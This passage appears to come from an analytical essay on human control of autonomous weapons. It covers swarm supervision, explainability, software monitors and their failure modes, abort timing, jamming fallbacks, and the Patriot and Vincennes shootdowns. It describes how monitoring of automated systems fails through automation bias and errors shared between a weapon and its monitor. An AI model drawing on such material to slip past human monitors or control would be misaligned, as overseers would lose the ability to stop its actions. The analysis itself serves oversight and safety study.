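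A good autopilot can fly unattended for much longer than that. But for an armed drone, the neglect time also depends on the surroundings. If a civilian can walk out of a doorway and into the blast area within 20 seconds, nobody can safely ignore the scene for longer. If each check takes 15 seconds, one operator can supervise two drones (20 ÷ 15 + 1 is about 2.3). Drones in a swarm also tend to reach the target area together, so they are likely to need attention at the same time.

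Field exercises seem to have produced different results. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFSET programme, in which teams deployed large mixed swarms of ground and air vehicles at urban training sites. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system built to let one operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) covers another team's test of one operator commanding more than 150. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied the operators' workload during the exercises in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). Adams told Mobility Engineering, in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, that their workload often crossed the threshold for overload, though only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions.

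They managed this by directing the vehicles in groups. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the operator to a quarterback who selects a "play" and makes small adjustments while the vehicles carry it out. The formula then applies to groups instead of single vehicles. An operator with a fan-out of five could supervise 50 drones as five groups of ten, if checking a whole group took only 15 seconds. That averages 1.5 seconds per drone, enough to see that a group is on course but hardly enough to see what each camera is pointing at. The exercises are good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but a completed mission does not show that the operator would have noticed one drone heading for the wrong doorway.

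Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested more directly how well people notice changes in a swarm. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight, viewers did worse than when its size stayed the same, and when it shrank by eight they did better. The participants were members of the public watching coloured shapes, but real swarms also change size abruptly as drones crash or join. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one universal limit on swarm size, because the limit varies so much with the task and how people interact with the swarm. The French company Thales has nonetheless begun flight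 trials of a swarm system meant for a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* (June 2026).

### What predictability, traceability and explainability give a monitor

At the September 2026 session in Geneva, governments argued over a paragraph that would require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan called these qualities the conditions for any human judgement about a weapon's effects. Russia objected that nobody had made clear what the terms meant or how they would apply in practice, and offered to help define them. The objection has some merit because the terms overlap and even supporters use them differently. But each quality can help someone monitoring a weapon.

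Predictability lets an operator compare a weapon's behaviour with what they expect it to do. An operator who knows that a munition should turn back at the river will notice that something is wrong if it crosses. If the munition might do almost anything, the operator cannot tell from the crossing that something is wrong. Reliability means that the munition turns back every time, so the operator can use one successful flight to predict the next.

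According to the United Nations transcript of a later sitting, the British delegate explained that engineers generally use "traceability" to mean the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output, not the ability to trace a weapon back to the person responsible. Most of the benefit comes after an attack, when investigators can establish, for example, that a sensor began to fail at 14:02 and warn other crews. During an attack, an operator can use a trace to check whether a target's position came from a live camera or from a report that is 40 minutes old.

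Explainability is the most useful of these qualities at the moment of decision, if the explanation contains something the operator can check. Suppose software labels a lorry as a missile launcher and highlights the long tube on its back. The operator can look at the tube and may see that it is a load of drainpipes. A label that reads "94% match" gives the operator nothing to check. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, and that designs that push users to verify the output themselves work better. Australia wanted the paragraph to require only that a system be adequately predictable and explainable, while Britain wanted the system's outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. Under either wording, someone will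 have to test the explanations on operators, because the engineers who built the software are poor judges of what a tired operator will understand.

People can misread even an accurate display. In the search for a launcher among 20 civilian lorries, a screen might correctly show that the software mistakes only 1% of civilian lorries for launchers. An operator might conclude that a lorry marked as a launcher is 99% certain to be one, when one in six marked lorries is civilian. Operators can also easily take an empty patch on a map to mean that nobody is there, when it means only that the sensors have detected nobody.

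A display can also draw attention to the wrong place. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's screen highlighted times when several of the four drones would need the operator at once and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators concentrated so much on improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones and could no longer manage all of them. Training is only a partial remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

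### Letting software do the monitoring

Software can watch 50 video feeds at once and, unlike a person, doesn't get bored. Hunt and colleagues expect it to take over most of the monitoring of swarms, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems. This makes good sense for monitoring the weapon's own condition, because low fuel, a lost data link or a crossed boundary is easy to define in numbers, and engineers can test the alarms on thousands of recorded flights.

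Watching for civilians is harder. Suppose software checks the surroundings of each of 50 drones once a minute, which makes 3,000 checks an hour, more than one person could do. Civilians are present in ten of these checks, and the software detects them in nine. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, or about 30 times. The operator then has about 39 alarms to look into, which takes less than ten minutes at 15 seconds each.

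But more than three-quarters of the alarms are false, and the operator will soon learn to expect false alarms. In the tenth case no alarm sounds, and an operator who has come to depend on alarms has no reason to look. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more civilians. Whoever sets the sensitivity decides how much risk to impose on people near the target, so a commander should choose it knowingly instead of inheriting a programmer's choice.

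The benefit also depends on whether the monitoring software and the weapon make the same mistakes. Suppose a weapon wrongly identifies 1% of civilian lorries as targets, and a separate monitor catches nine in ten of these errors. Only one civilian lorry in a thousand would then be misidentified without the monitor catching it. That calculation fails if both systems use the same camera and were trained on the same pictures, because a tarpaulin that causes an error in one will probably cause the same error in the other. A monitor with a different kind of sensor costs more, but it is much more likely to catch the error.

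Software will also miss changes it was not programmed to detect. If the ships that a strike was meant to protect have already sailed, the video feed will not show it. A more capable system that processed orders and radio traffic might detect the change, but someone would then have to check that it had interpreted them correctly.

An abstract in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* describes a general version of this problem, which researchers call the "substitution myth". Giving a person's work to a machine creates new work, because someone has to make sure the machine does it properly. A few people can check the software at a much slower pace than the software checks the drones, so this need not lead to an endless chain of monitors. Before a mission, they can feed the software recordings with known faults. During the mission, they can occasionally insert a simulated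 pedestrian to see whether the alarm sounds and the operator responds. Afterwards, they need to review samples of video from periods with no alarms, because the alarm log will show only the civilians that the software found.

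## Control: being able to start, change or stop an attack

An operator who sees children walking towards a missile's target can protect them only if the missile still responds to orders. Nuclear planners, who have worried about this problem longest, distinguish two kinds of control. *Positive control* means that a weapon acts when the proper authority orders it to, and *negative control* means that it never acts otherwise, whether through an accident, a fault or a crew firing without permission.

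Nuclear weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one, but measures that strengthen one of these guarantees tend to weaken the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, as War on the Rocks explains. A government that stores its warheads apart from its missiles makes an unauthorised launch very difficult, but an enemy who strikes first may destroy the warheads before anyone can fit them. If it gives armed missiles to submarine captains who may fire on their own judgement, it can be surer of retaliating, but one captain's mistake could start a nuclear war. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis risk unintended escalation, even if neither side has crossed the other's red lines.

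Leaders have sometimes accepted that risk for the sake of speed. A chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* discusses a memorandum by President Eisenhower on *pre-delegation*, in which a leader authorises force in advance without knowing exactly when or how subordinates will use it. A commander who launches a Harpy does something similar on a small scale, although a human subordinate, unlike a Harpy, can reconsider the attack.

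Conventional weapons also need both positive and negative control. A ship's gun lacks positive control if it fails to fire at an incoming missile, and negative control if it opens fire during a maintenance check. An order to stop involves both kinds of control, because the operator needs a reliable link to send it, but an enemy who breaks into that link might also send orders.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

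On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the United States and China had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

The wording covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warnings, intelligence and plans that lead up to it. A president who personally made that decision in a few minutes, based on a false alarm from software, would still comply. France and Britain have made a broader commitment to human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

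In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than the US–Chinese statement. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly's disarmament committee backed the draft by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, France and Britain voted against it, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained. France and Britain voted against a text that took note of their own policy, so they were presumably objecting to outside regulation of their arsenals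 and not to human control itself.

Xi and Donald Trump returned to the subject in Washington in September 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. The Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that there were no major breakthroughs. Lonergan calls the dialogue and the channel confidence-building measures because they include no means of enforcement or verification.

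Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow software that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but they have made no formal commitments to renounce it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference boycotted by all nine nuclear-armed states, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on those nine to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

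### From approval to self-destruction

Operators of conventional weapons can intervene before or after launch. With a person in the loop, an attack needs that person's approval, while with a person on the loop, it can proceed unless that person vetoes it. The difference matters most when the operator is distracted, confused or dead, because only an attack that needs approval is prevented when the operator doesn't respond.

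After launch, an operator may be able to *redirect* a weapon to a different target, as the U.S. Navy wanted to do with its Tactical Tomahawk. An operator can *abort* an attack by steering the missile into open ground or leaving its warhead unarmed. Operators can *recall* many drones for later use, but not missiles. *Self-destruction*, on command or by a timer, is usually the last resort because falling wreckage can cause harm.

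The options for changing or stopping an attack end at different times. A drone with an hour's fuel may be able to fly home only during the first half-hour, while its operator can still abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. A complete description of a weapon therefore includes how its operator can stop it and until when.

Armed forces sometimes add control to a weapon they already own. An early version of Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, worked only in an autonomous mode. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, report that this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser. Laser guidance also gives the crew some control after launch. The missile homes in on the laser spot, so the crew can draw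 it away from a target by moving the spot early enough.

### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, when he proposed a scale of human supervision. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted it from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
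2. Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey regards level 1 as ideal, accepts level 2 if the person has the time and attention to deliberate, and rejects the other levels. He bases this on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Automatic thinking suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle may look hostile until somebody looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. Deliberate thinking could correct the mistake, but stress and haste easily disrupt it.

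Sharkey's objection to level 3 is automation bias, which he says Cummings's research on supervising Tomahawk missiles demonstrated. Level 4 adds time pressure, and Sharkey thinks it also undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians, because the attack proceeds by default. His example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three airmen. Amoroso and Tamburrini blame the same incidents on automation bias. The explanations are compatible, since people in a hurry are less likely to check a machine's output.

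Amoroso and Tamburrini use almost the same scale but vary the required level with the situation. Levels 1 and 2 are their default. They would permit level 3 if people had already chosen the target during planning and the operator only had to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. They would also permit it in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, where the person approving the attack could still check for wounded or surrendering soldiers. They accept level 4 only for purely defensive systems such as Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming shells, rockets or missiles. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

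This is more practical than Sharkey's version, which would forbid a warship from leaving Phalanx in automatic mode even on an empty ocean with a missile approaching. The scale also depends heavily on time, which it doesn't measure. An officer with an hour to examine one target that software has selected (level 3) can deliberate far more than an officer with ten seconds to choose from a list of six (level 2), though automation bias would still be a danger for the first officer.

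Sharkey's conditions for control also include a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. This condition makes more sense applied to the attack as a whole than to each projectile. Read strictly, as a requirement to be able to stop every projectile in flight, it would rule out ordinary artillery. A gun crew can stop firing before the next shell, even though it cannot call back one already fired.

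### Having the button and having the authority

An engineer inspecting a weapon may find that a human can stop it, even though in practice the operator probably won't. For example, the operator may have a working abort button, but standing orders reserve the decision to abort for a duty officer in another building. Or perhaps no order forbids the operator to press it, but the last person who did so spent a week explaining the loss of an expensive missile, and nobody has ever asked an operator to explain a strike that went ahead.

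Conversely, a commander may have the authority to cancel a strike but be unable to do so because the missile has no radio receiver. Even someone with both the authority and the ability needs enough time to use them.

Militaries sometimes deliberately separate having a weapon from being able to use it. Electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, for example, prevent crews from arming them without a code from higher command. In other cases, policy alone limits a machine, and an order could remove the limit without a new machine. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot for the border with North Korea, can reportedly work in a fully autonomous mode, although Amoroso and Tamburrini found no sign that the army had activated it.

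For most attacks, it makes sense to let few people start a strike and many people stop it. Wrongly aborting a strike usually wastes a missile and an opportunity, while wrongly completing one may kill a family. Missile defence is different, because wrongly stopping an interception can let an incoming missile sink a ship. A force can test whether its operators have the authority to stop an attack in practice by running exercises in which aborting is the correct decision. It should record how many operators abort and how their superiors react.

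### Is there enough time?

To stop or change an attack, someone has to notice a problem, judge what to do and send a command, and the command has to take effect. All this has to fit into the time left:

noticing + judging + sending + taking effect < time left

In a hypothetical attack, a missile is 60 seconds from its target when children appear on the video. The operator needs 15 seconds to notice them and 20 to decide that they are in danger. The satellite link takes 2 seconds to carry the abort command, and the missile needs 10 to steer clear. The total is 47 seconds, so the abort succeeds with 13 seconds to spare. With the same equipment, if the operator must first ask the duty officer, which takes 25 seconds, the total rises to 72 seconds and the missile hits the target.

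Defending a ship leaves much less time. If a ship's radar detects incoming missiles at 12 kilometres, and its defences must hit them at least 1.5 kilometres away because debris from a nearer interception could still strike the ship, a missile has 10.5 kilometres to cover between those points. This takes 35 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and just under 12 seconds at 900 metres a second.

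The radar takes 4 seconds to confirm the track and raise the alarm. An officer takes 10 seconds to judge whether the object is hostile and 1 second to give the order. The interceptor takes 5 seconds to launch and reach the missile. These steps take 20 seconds in total. Against the slower missile, the crew have 15 seconds left, which they could use to check the object again or to fire again if the first shot misses.

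Against the faster missile they are more than eight seconds too late. An automatic system that skips the officer's judgement needs only 10 seconds and can save the ship, but only just. A veto would not help much, because the officer would have less than two seconds to use it before the interceptor had to launch. To give the officer the full 10 seconds, the ship would have to detect the missile at 19.5 kilometres (20 seconds at 900 metres a second, plus the last 1.5 kilometres). A stronger radar may not detect a wave-skimming missile that far away, because the horizon hides it until it is close. A helicopter or a second ship further out might detect it sooner.

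The crew still decide when to switch the automatic mode on, and if the system fires at a friendly helicopter, they may be able to switch it off before it fires at another. But they no longer have useful control over each shot, and if several missiles arrive at once, the officer's attention is a further limit. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote that some defensive tasks may be too fast for people to follow. They suggest a special regime for these, with displays that colour each incoming object according to how closely it resembles a known projectile. Such a display might help an officer judge faster, but hardly within two seconds. For the fastest attacks, then, the veto that puts a system at level 4 is largely nominal, and whether the system is acceptable has to depend on when and where the crew switch it on.

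### When the enemy jams the link

An operator needs a communications link to control a weapon after launch, and an enemy can jam a radio link with noise. The operator may lose the video from the weapon, the ability to send it commands, or both. The weapon then follows whatever instructions its designers and users gave it for this situation.

Jamming is an everyday problem in the war in Ukraine, where both armies fly small explosive drones by video link and try to jam the other side's. The link tends to fail as a drone descends towards its target, because trees and buildings block the signal and the vehicle under attack may carry a jammer. By 2025 both sides were using drones with automatic terminal guidance to get around this. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks that part of the camera image and steers the drone into the vehicle, with or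 without a link.

A drone that works this way is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. Its pilot is in a similar position to the gunner of a Javelin. If the link fails 400 metres from the target and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, nobody can stop it for the last 20 seconds. The crew of the vehicle could climb out and surrender in that time. The software may also lose the vehicle behind a tree and start tracking a similar one on the other side.

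Both armies also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away almost until impact. The spool adds weight, and the fibre limits the range and can snag or break. Still, the fibre gives an army that faces jamming at least one way to keep control of a short-range drone.

Terminal guidance is only one possible fallback. Designers can choose among several, which leave people with very different amounts of control.

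| What the weapon does without a link | What remains of the human decision | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to base | No attack without a working link | A jammer is enough to defeat the attack, and false satellite signals may lead the drone astray |
| Circles until the link returns | The operator may regain full control | It uses up fuel and is easy to shoot down |
| Lands or destroys itself | The attack ends for certain | The weapon or its wreckage comes down wherever it happens to be |
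| Continues to the target the operator marked | The choice of target | Nobody can abort, and the software may switch to a similar object |
| Searches for anything that fits a target profile | Only the profile and the operating limits | The enemy's jamming turns it into an autonomous weapon |

The choice of what a drone does after losing its link raises the always/never dilemma again. Flying on favours positive control, since the drone will carry out its original order even if the enemy jams the link, while turning back favours negative control. The last fallback in the table is the most troubling, because the enemy determines when a person stops choosing the targets. A commander who approved a semi-autonomous attack may get an autonomous one, at a time and place that depend on where the jammer is.

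Designers can combine these responses. A drone might continue if the pilot has marked a target and impact is less than five seconds away, and otherwise turn back. The commander needs to know the chosen combination before launch, because jamming may block every later instruction.

### Can earlier decisions replace a late veto?

The ship example raises a serious objection to requiring real-time control. If a person must approve every interception, anyone with fast enough missiles can sink the ship, because even the best-trained officer cannot recognise, assess and approve a target in under two seconds.

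One reply is that people can exercise control earlier, through operating limits. Before entering dangerous waters, the captain can restrict the automatic mode to objects flying towards the ship above a certain speed, and block the sector where friendly helicopters operate. The Dutch government has applied this reasoning to weapons in general, arguing that commanders exercise meaningful human control in what specialists call the "wider loop", while planning the attack, even if nobody can intervene later.

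Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the surroundings may change after launch. They grant that the Dutch approach has some use when planners already know that a military target exists and where it is, but it is much less helpful when a weapon looks for targets that turn up along the way. If civilians are present, the state still owes them a duty of care but has given up its ability to influence what happens to them. The problem is worst with loitering weapons, because the conditions that justified the launch have longer to change.

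Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception for limits so tight that every strike can be traced to a person's choice. They count it as level 1 when a crew fire a salvo at one specific line of tanks and the missiles only divide the tanks among themselves. They do not extend the exception to a Brimstone that searches a "kill box", an area the operator has marked out, although they call it a borderline case. The missile picks the targets, although the operator must believe that the box contains valid ones, or the missile would be wasted.

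An early decision can replace a late one better when the important evidence is recent at the time the weapon fires. An object flying at the ship at 900 metres a second is almost certainly a missile, and the radar measured its speed and course a moment ago. The captain's rule may be hours old, but the system applies it to fresh information that establishes nearly everything important. A missile searching a kill box has equally fresh information about a vehicle's shape but, like a Harpy, none about who is nearby.

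By the same reasoning, the decision to rely on a veto should depend less on whether a system is purely defensive than on whether anything harmless that it might mistake for a missile could be flying nearby. Patriot is a defensive system, but it shot down two friendly aircraft in an area where many friendly aircraft were flying. A captain far out at sea can often rule out the presence of anything harmless, but a battery commander near a busy air base cannot.

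The argument from speed is also weaker for attack than for defence. A defender has to respond when a missile arrives, whereas an attacker can usually choose when to strike and can wait for a person to check the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that tying attacks to human reaction times would also keep war from moving too fast for the people fighting it. However, an enemy may not accept the same restraint, and some targets must be attacked quickly. If a mobile launcher is a minute away from firing at a city, a commander who delays to check the surrounding street again may risk more lives than the check could save.

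## Why each function fails without the others

Direction, monitoring and control form a feedback loop, as in a thermostat. Somebody chooses 20 degrees, a thermometer measures the room, and a switch turns the heating on or off when the temperature differs from the setting. In an attack, direction sets the standard, monitoring measures how far events have departed from it, and control corrects the departure. For example, a commander who delays a strike to check the street again is comparing the scene with the purpose and limits of the attack, and is ready to call it off if the scene no longer matches them.

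### Where an attack differs from a thermostat

Nobody can undo an explosion, so the people governing an attack have to act on a forecast, before anything has visibly gone wrong and while a command can still take effect. By contrast, a thermostat can correct an error after it occurs, because an overheated room cools once the boiler is cut off.

Several people usually share the direction, monitoring and control of an attack, so they must pass information to one another. The commander who set the limits may be asleep when an analyst notices that the target has moved, and the operator with the abort button may hear about it from a third person. People often pass on a judgement ("it's a fighter") rather than the data behind it, and the listener cannot tell from the message how good the evidence was.

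Legal judgement fits the thermostat model worst. Anyone who can read a thermometer can tell that 17 degrees is three below a target of 20, but proportionality has no such scale, and two competent commanders watching the same video may disagree about it. A better camera can show that three people have entered the building, but someone must still decide whether the attack has become excessive. The operator may have to refer that decision back to whoever set the limits, and that person may then change them, whereas a thermostat has no means of revising its own target.

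### Removing one function at a time

Take again the strike on a launcher that threatens ships leaving a port, with the missile already in flight. The operator has a clear video picture, a working abort button and permission to use it, but nobody has explained what the strike is for or how much risk to bystanders the commander has accepted. The operator sees the last ship leave and a man hanging out washing near the launcher. The operator has no standard for using the veto beyond the legal minimum and has to invent one, and the operator on the next shift may invent a different one. Monitoring also suffers, because someone who doesn't know that the ships matter has no reason to look at the harbour.

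Now suppose the commander has explained everything but the video has failed. The operator can still abort strikes but can't see which ones have gone wrong. If 10 strikes in every 1,000 have gone wrong in a way a person could have seen on the video, an operator who aborts one strike in ten at random will stop 100 of them, on average 99 good ones and one bad one. An operator who never aborts will let all ten bad ones through. A standing order to abort whenever the video fails would make better use of the veto, but somebody has to give that order beforehand, which is a form of direction.

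Finally, suppose the operator knows the limits and sees children beside the launcher, but the missile cannot receive commands. The operator can only watch, and may later get the blame. Monitoring without control cannot protect these children, but it has some value over a series of attacks, because what the operator saw can delay the next missile or help investigators.

A function that is missing entirely, as in these cases, is easy to recognise. But in the accidents that official inquiries have examined most closely, all three functions existed and people believed they were working.

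### Two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

The American Patriot system defends troops and cities against aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object and its software classifies it. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States built to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space. He argues that Safeguard's logic suited a sky containing almost nothing but warheads, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly.

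Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado, killing both airmen.

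The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found faults in all three functions. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have checked a simpler IFF code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.

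The crew could have held their fire. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because an operator who could question the software's classification given a minute can do little more than obey it in ten seconds.

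Direction failed first in this case, long before the flight, when people wrote too broad a target profile and rules of engagement that let a crew act on it. U.S. Central Command's investigators instead emphasised the IFF failure and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). A working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado, but a profile that treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy depends on friendly equipment never failing. The crew's compliance with the rules is also evidence that the rules were at fault.

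Commanders responded by having Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The system could remain in automatic mode, but it would not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to give people a chance to check the target again. This safeguard failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

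According to Central Command's account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre instead all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch. In both accounts, monitoring failed first, because people accepted a false missile track. If Hawley is right, the failure then spread to control. The director had the authority to give orders and a command that worked, but the command did more than he intended because he did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in.

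An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### What the Patriot inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. First, the main military form of identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, the air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the airspace, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews were taught to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not the war they were in, where Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in about 30 days while coalition aircraft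 flew some 41,000 sorties.

Those figures show how a system can be both accurate and dangerous. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, an error rate few tests would detect. But those two shootdowns were 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles did damage. It also recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

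More involvement would have helped only if the operators had known how to use it. Hawley describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", which took hold after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified objects, but this did not reach the training courses. The Army's board criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for such poorly trained crews. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

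The causes reinforced one another. Designers handed classification to the software, the Army trained people as if classification were no longer their job, and inexperienced crews then had no basis for overruling the software. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the manual specifies.

The first remedy overcorrected. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that permission would often arrive too late to stop a ballistic missile, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Army later gave crews more help in questioning the software and added the 2003 incidents to their training, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred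 in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil-military airport. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing 290 people. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system and found that they differed on almost everything that might have identified the aircraft.

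| | What the ship's system recorded | What the captain heard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification signal | Only a code of the type civil aircraft use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | A steady climb from take-off to 13,500 feet | Falling rapidly |
| Speed | About 370 to 385 knots over the last miles | Increasing |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide civil airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Veering off into an attack position |

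The error began when an identification operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off. The zone from which his equipment collected IFF signals stayed near the airport instead of following the airliner, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

A second crew member, the tactical information coordinator, became convinced that a fighter was attacking. In the last half-minute before the order to fire, he reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. The air-warfare officer repeated this to Rogers without checking the console directly in front of him. Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and did not normally use such a console. The large screen could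 not show height. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

Rogers had the authority to defend his ship, and he turned the firing key. He had also told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he intended to shoot down an F-14 unless it turned away. Less agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. But Less had no usable live data link and could judge only what Rogers told him, so his approval was a second decision based on the same mistaken report.

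The captain of the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, saw the aircraft at about 11,000 feet, correctly decided that it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Some of his reasons did not apply to Rogers, such as the fact that the aircraft would not pass close to *Sides*. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a passenger flight and reporting this to a more senior officer, who did not remember hearing it. *Sides* was by then under Rogers's tactical command, but its captain's assessment never reached him.

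The official reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would probably have done the same. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, direction failed first, because the standard was to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile until its pilot proved otherwise. The airliner's pilot was busy with the climb and probably not listening to the emergency frequency on which the ship was calling him.

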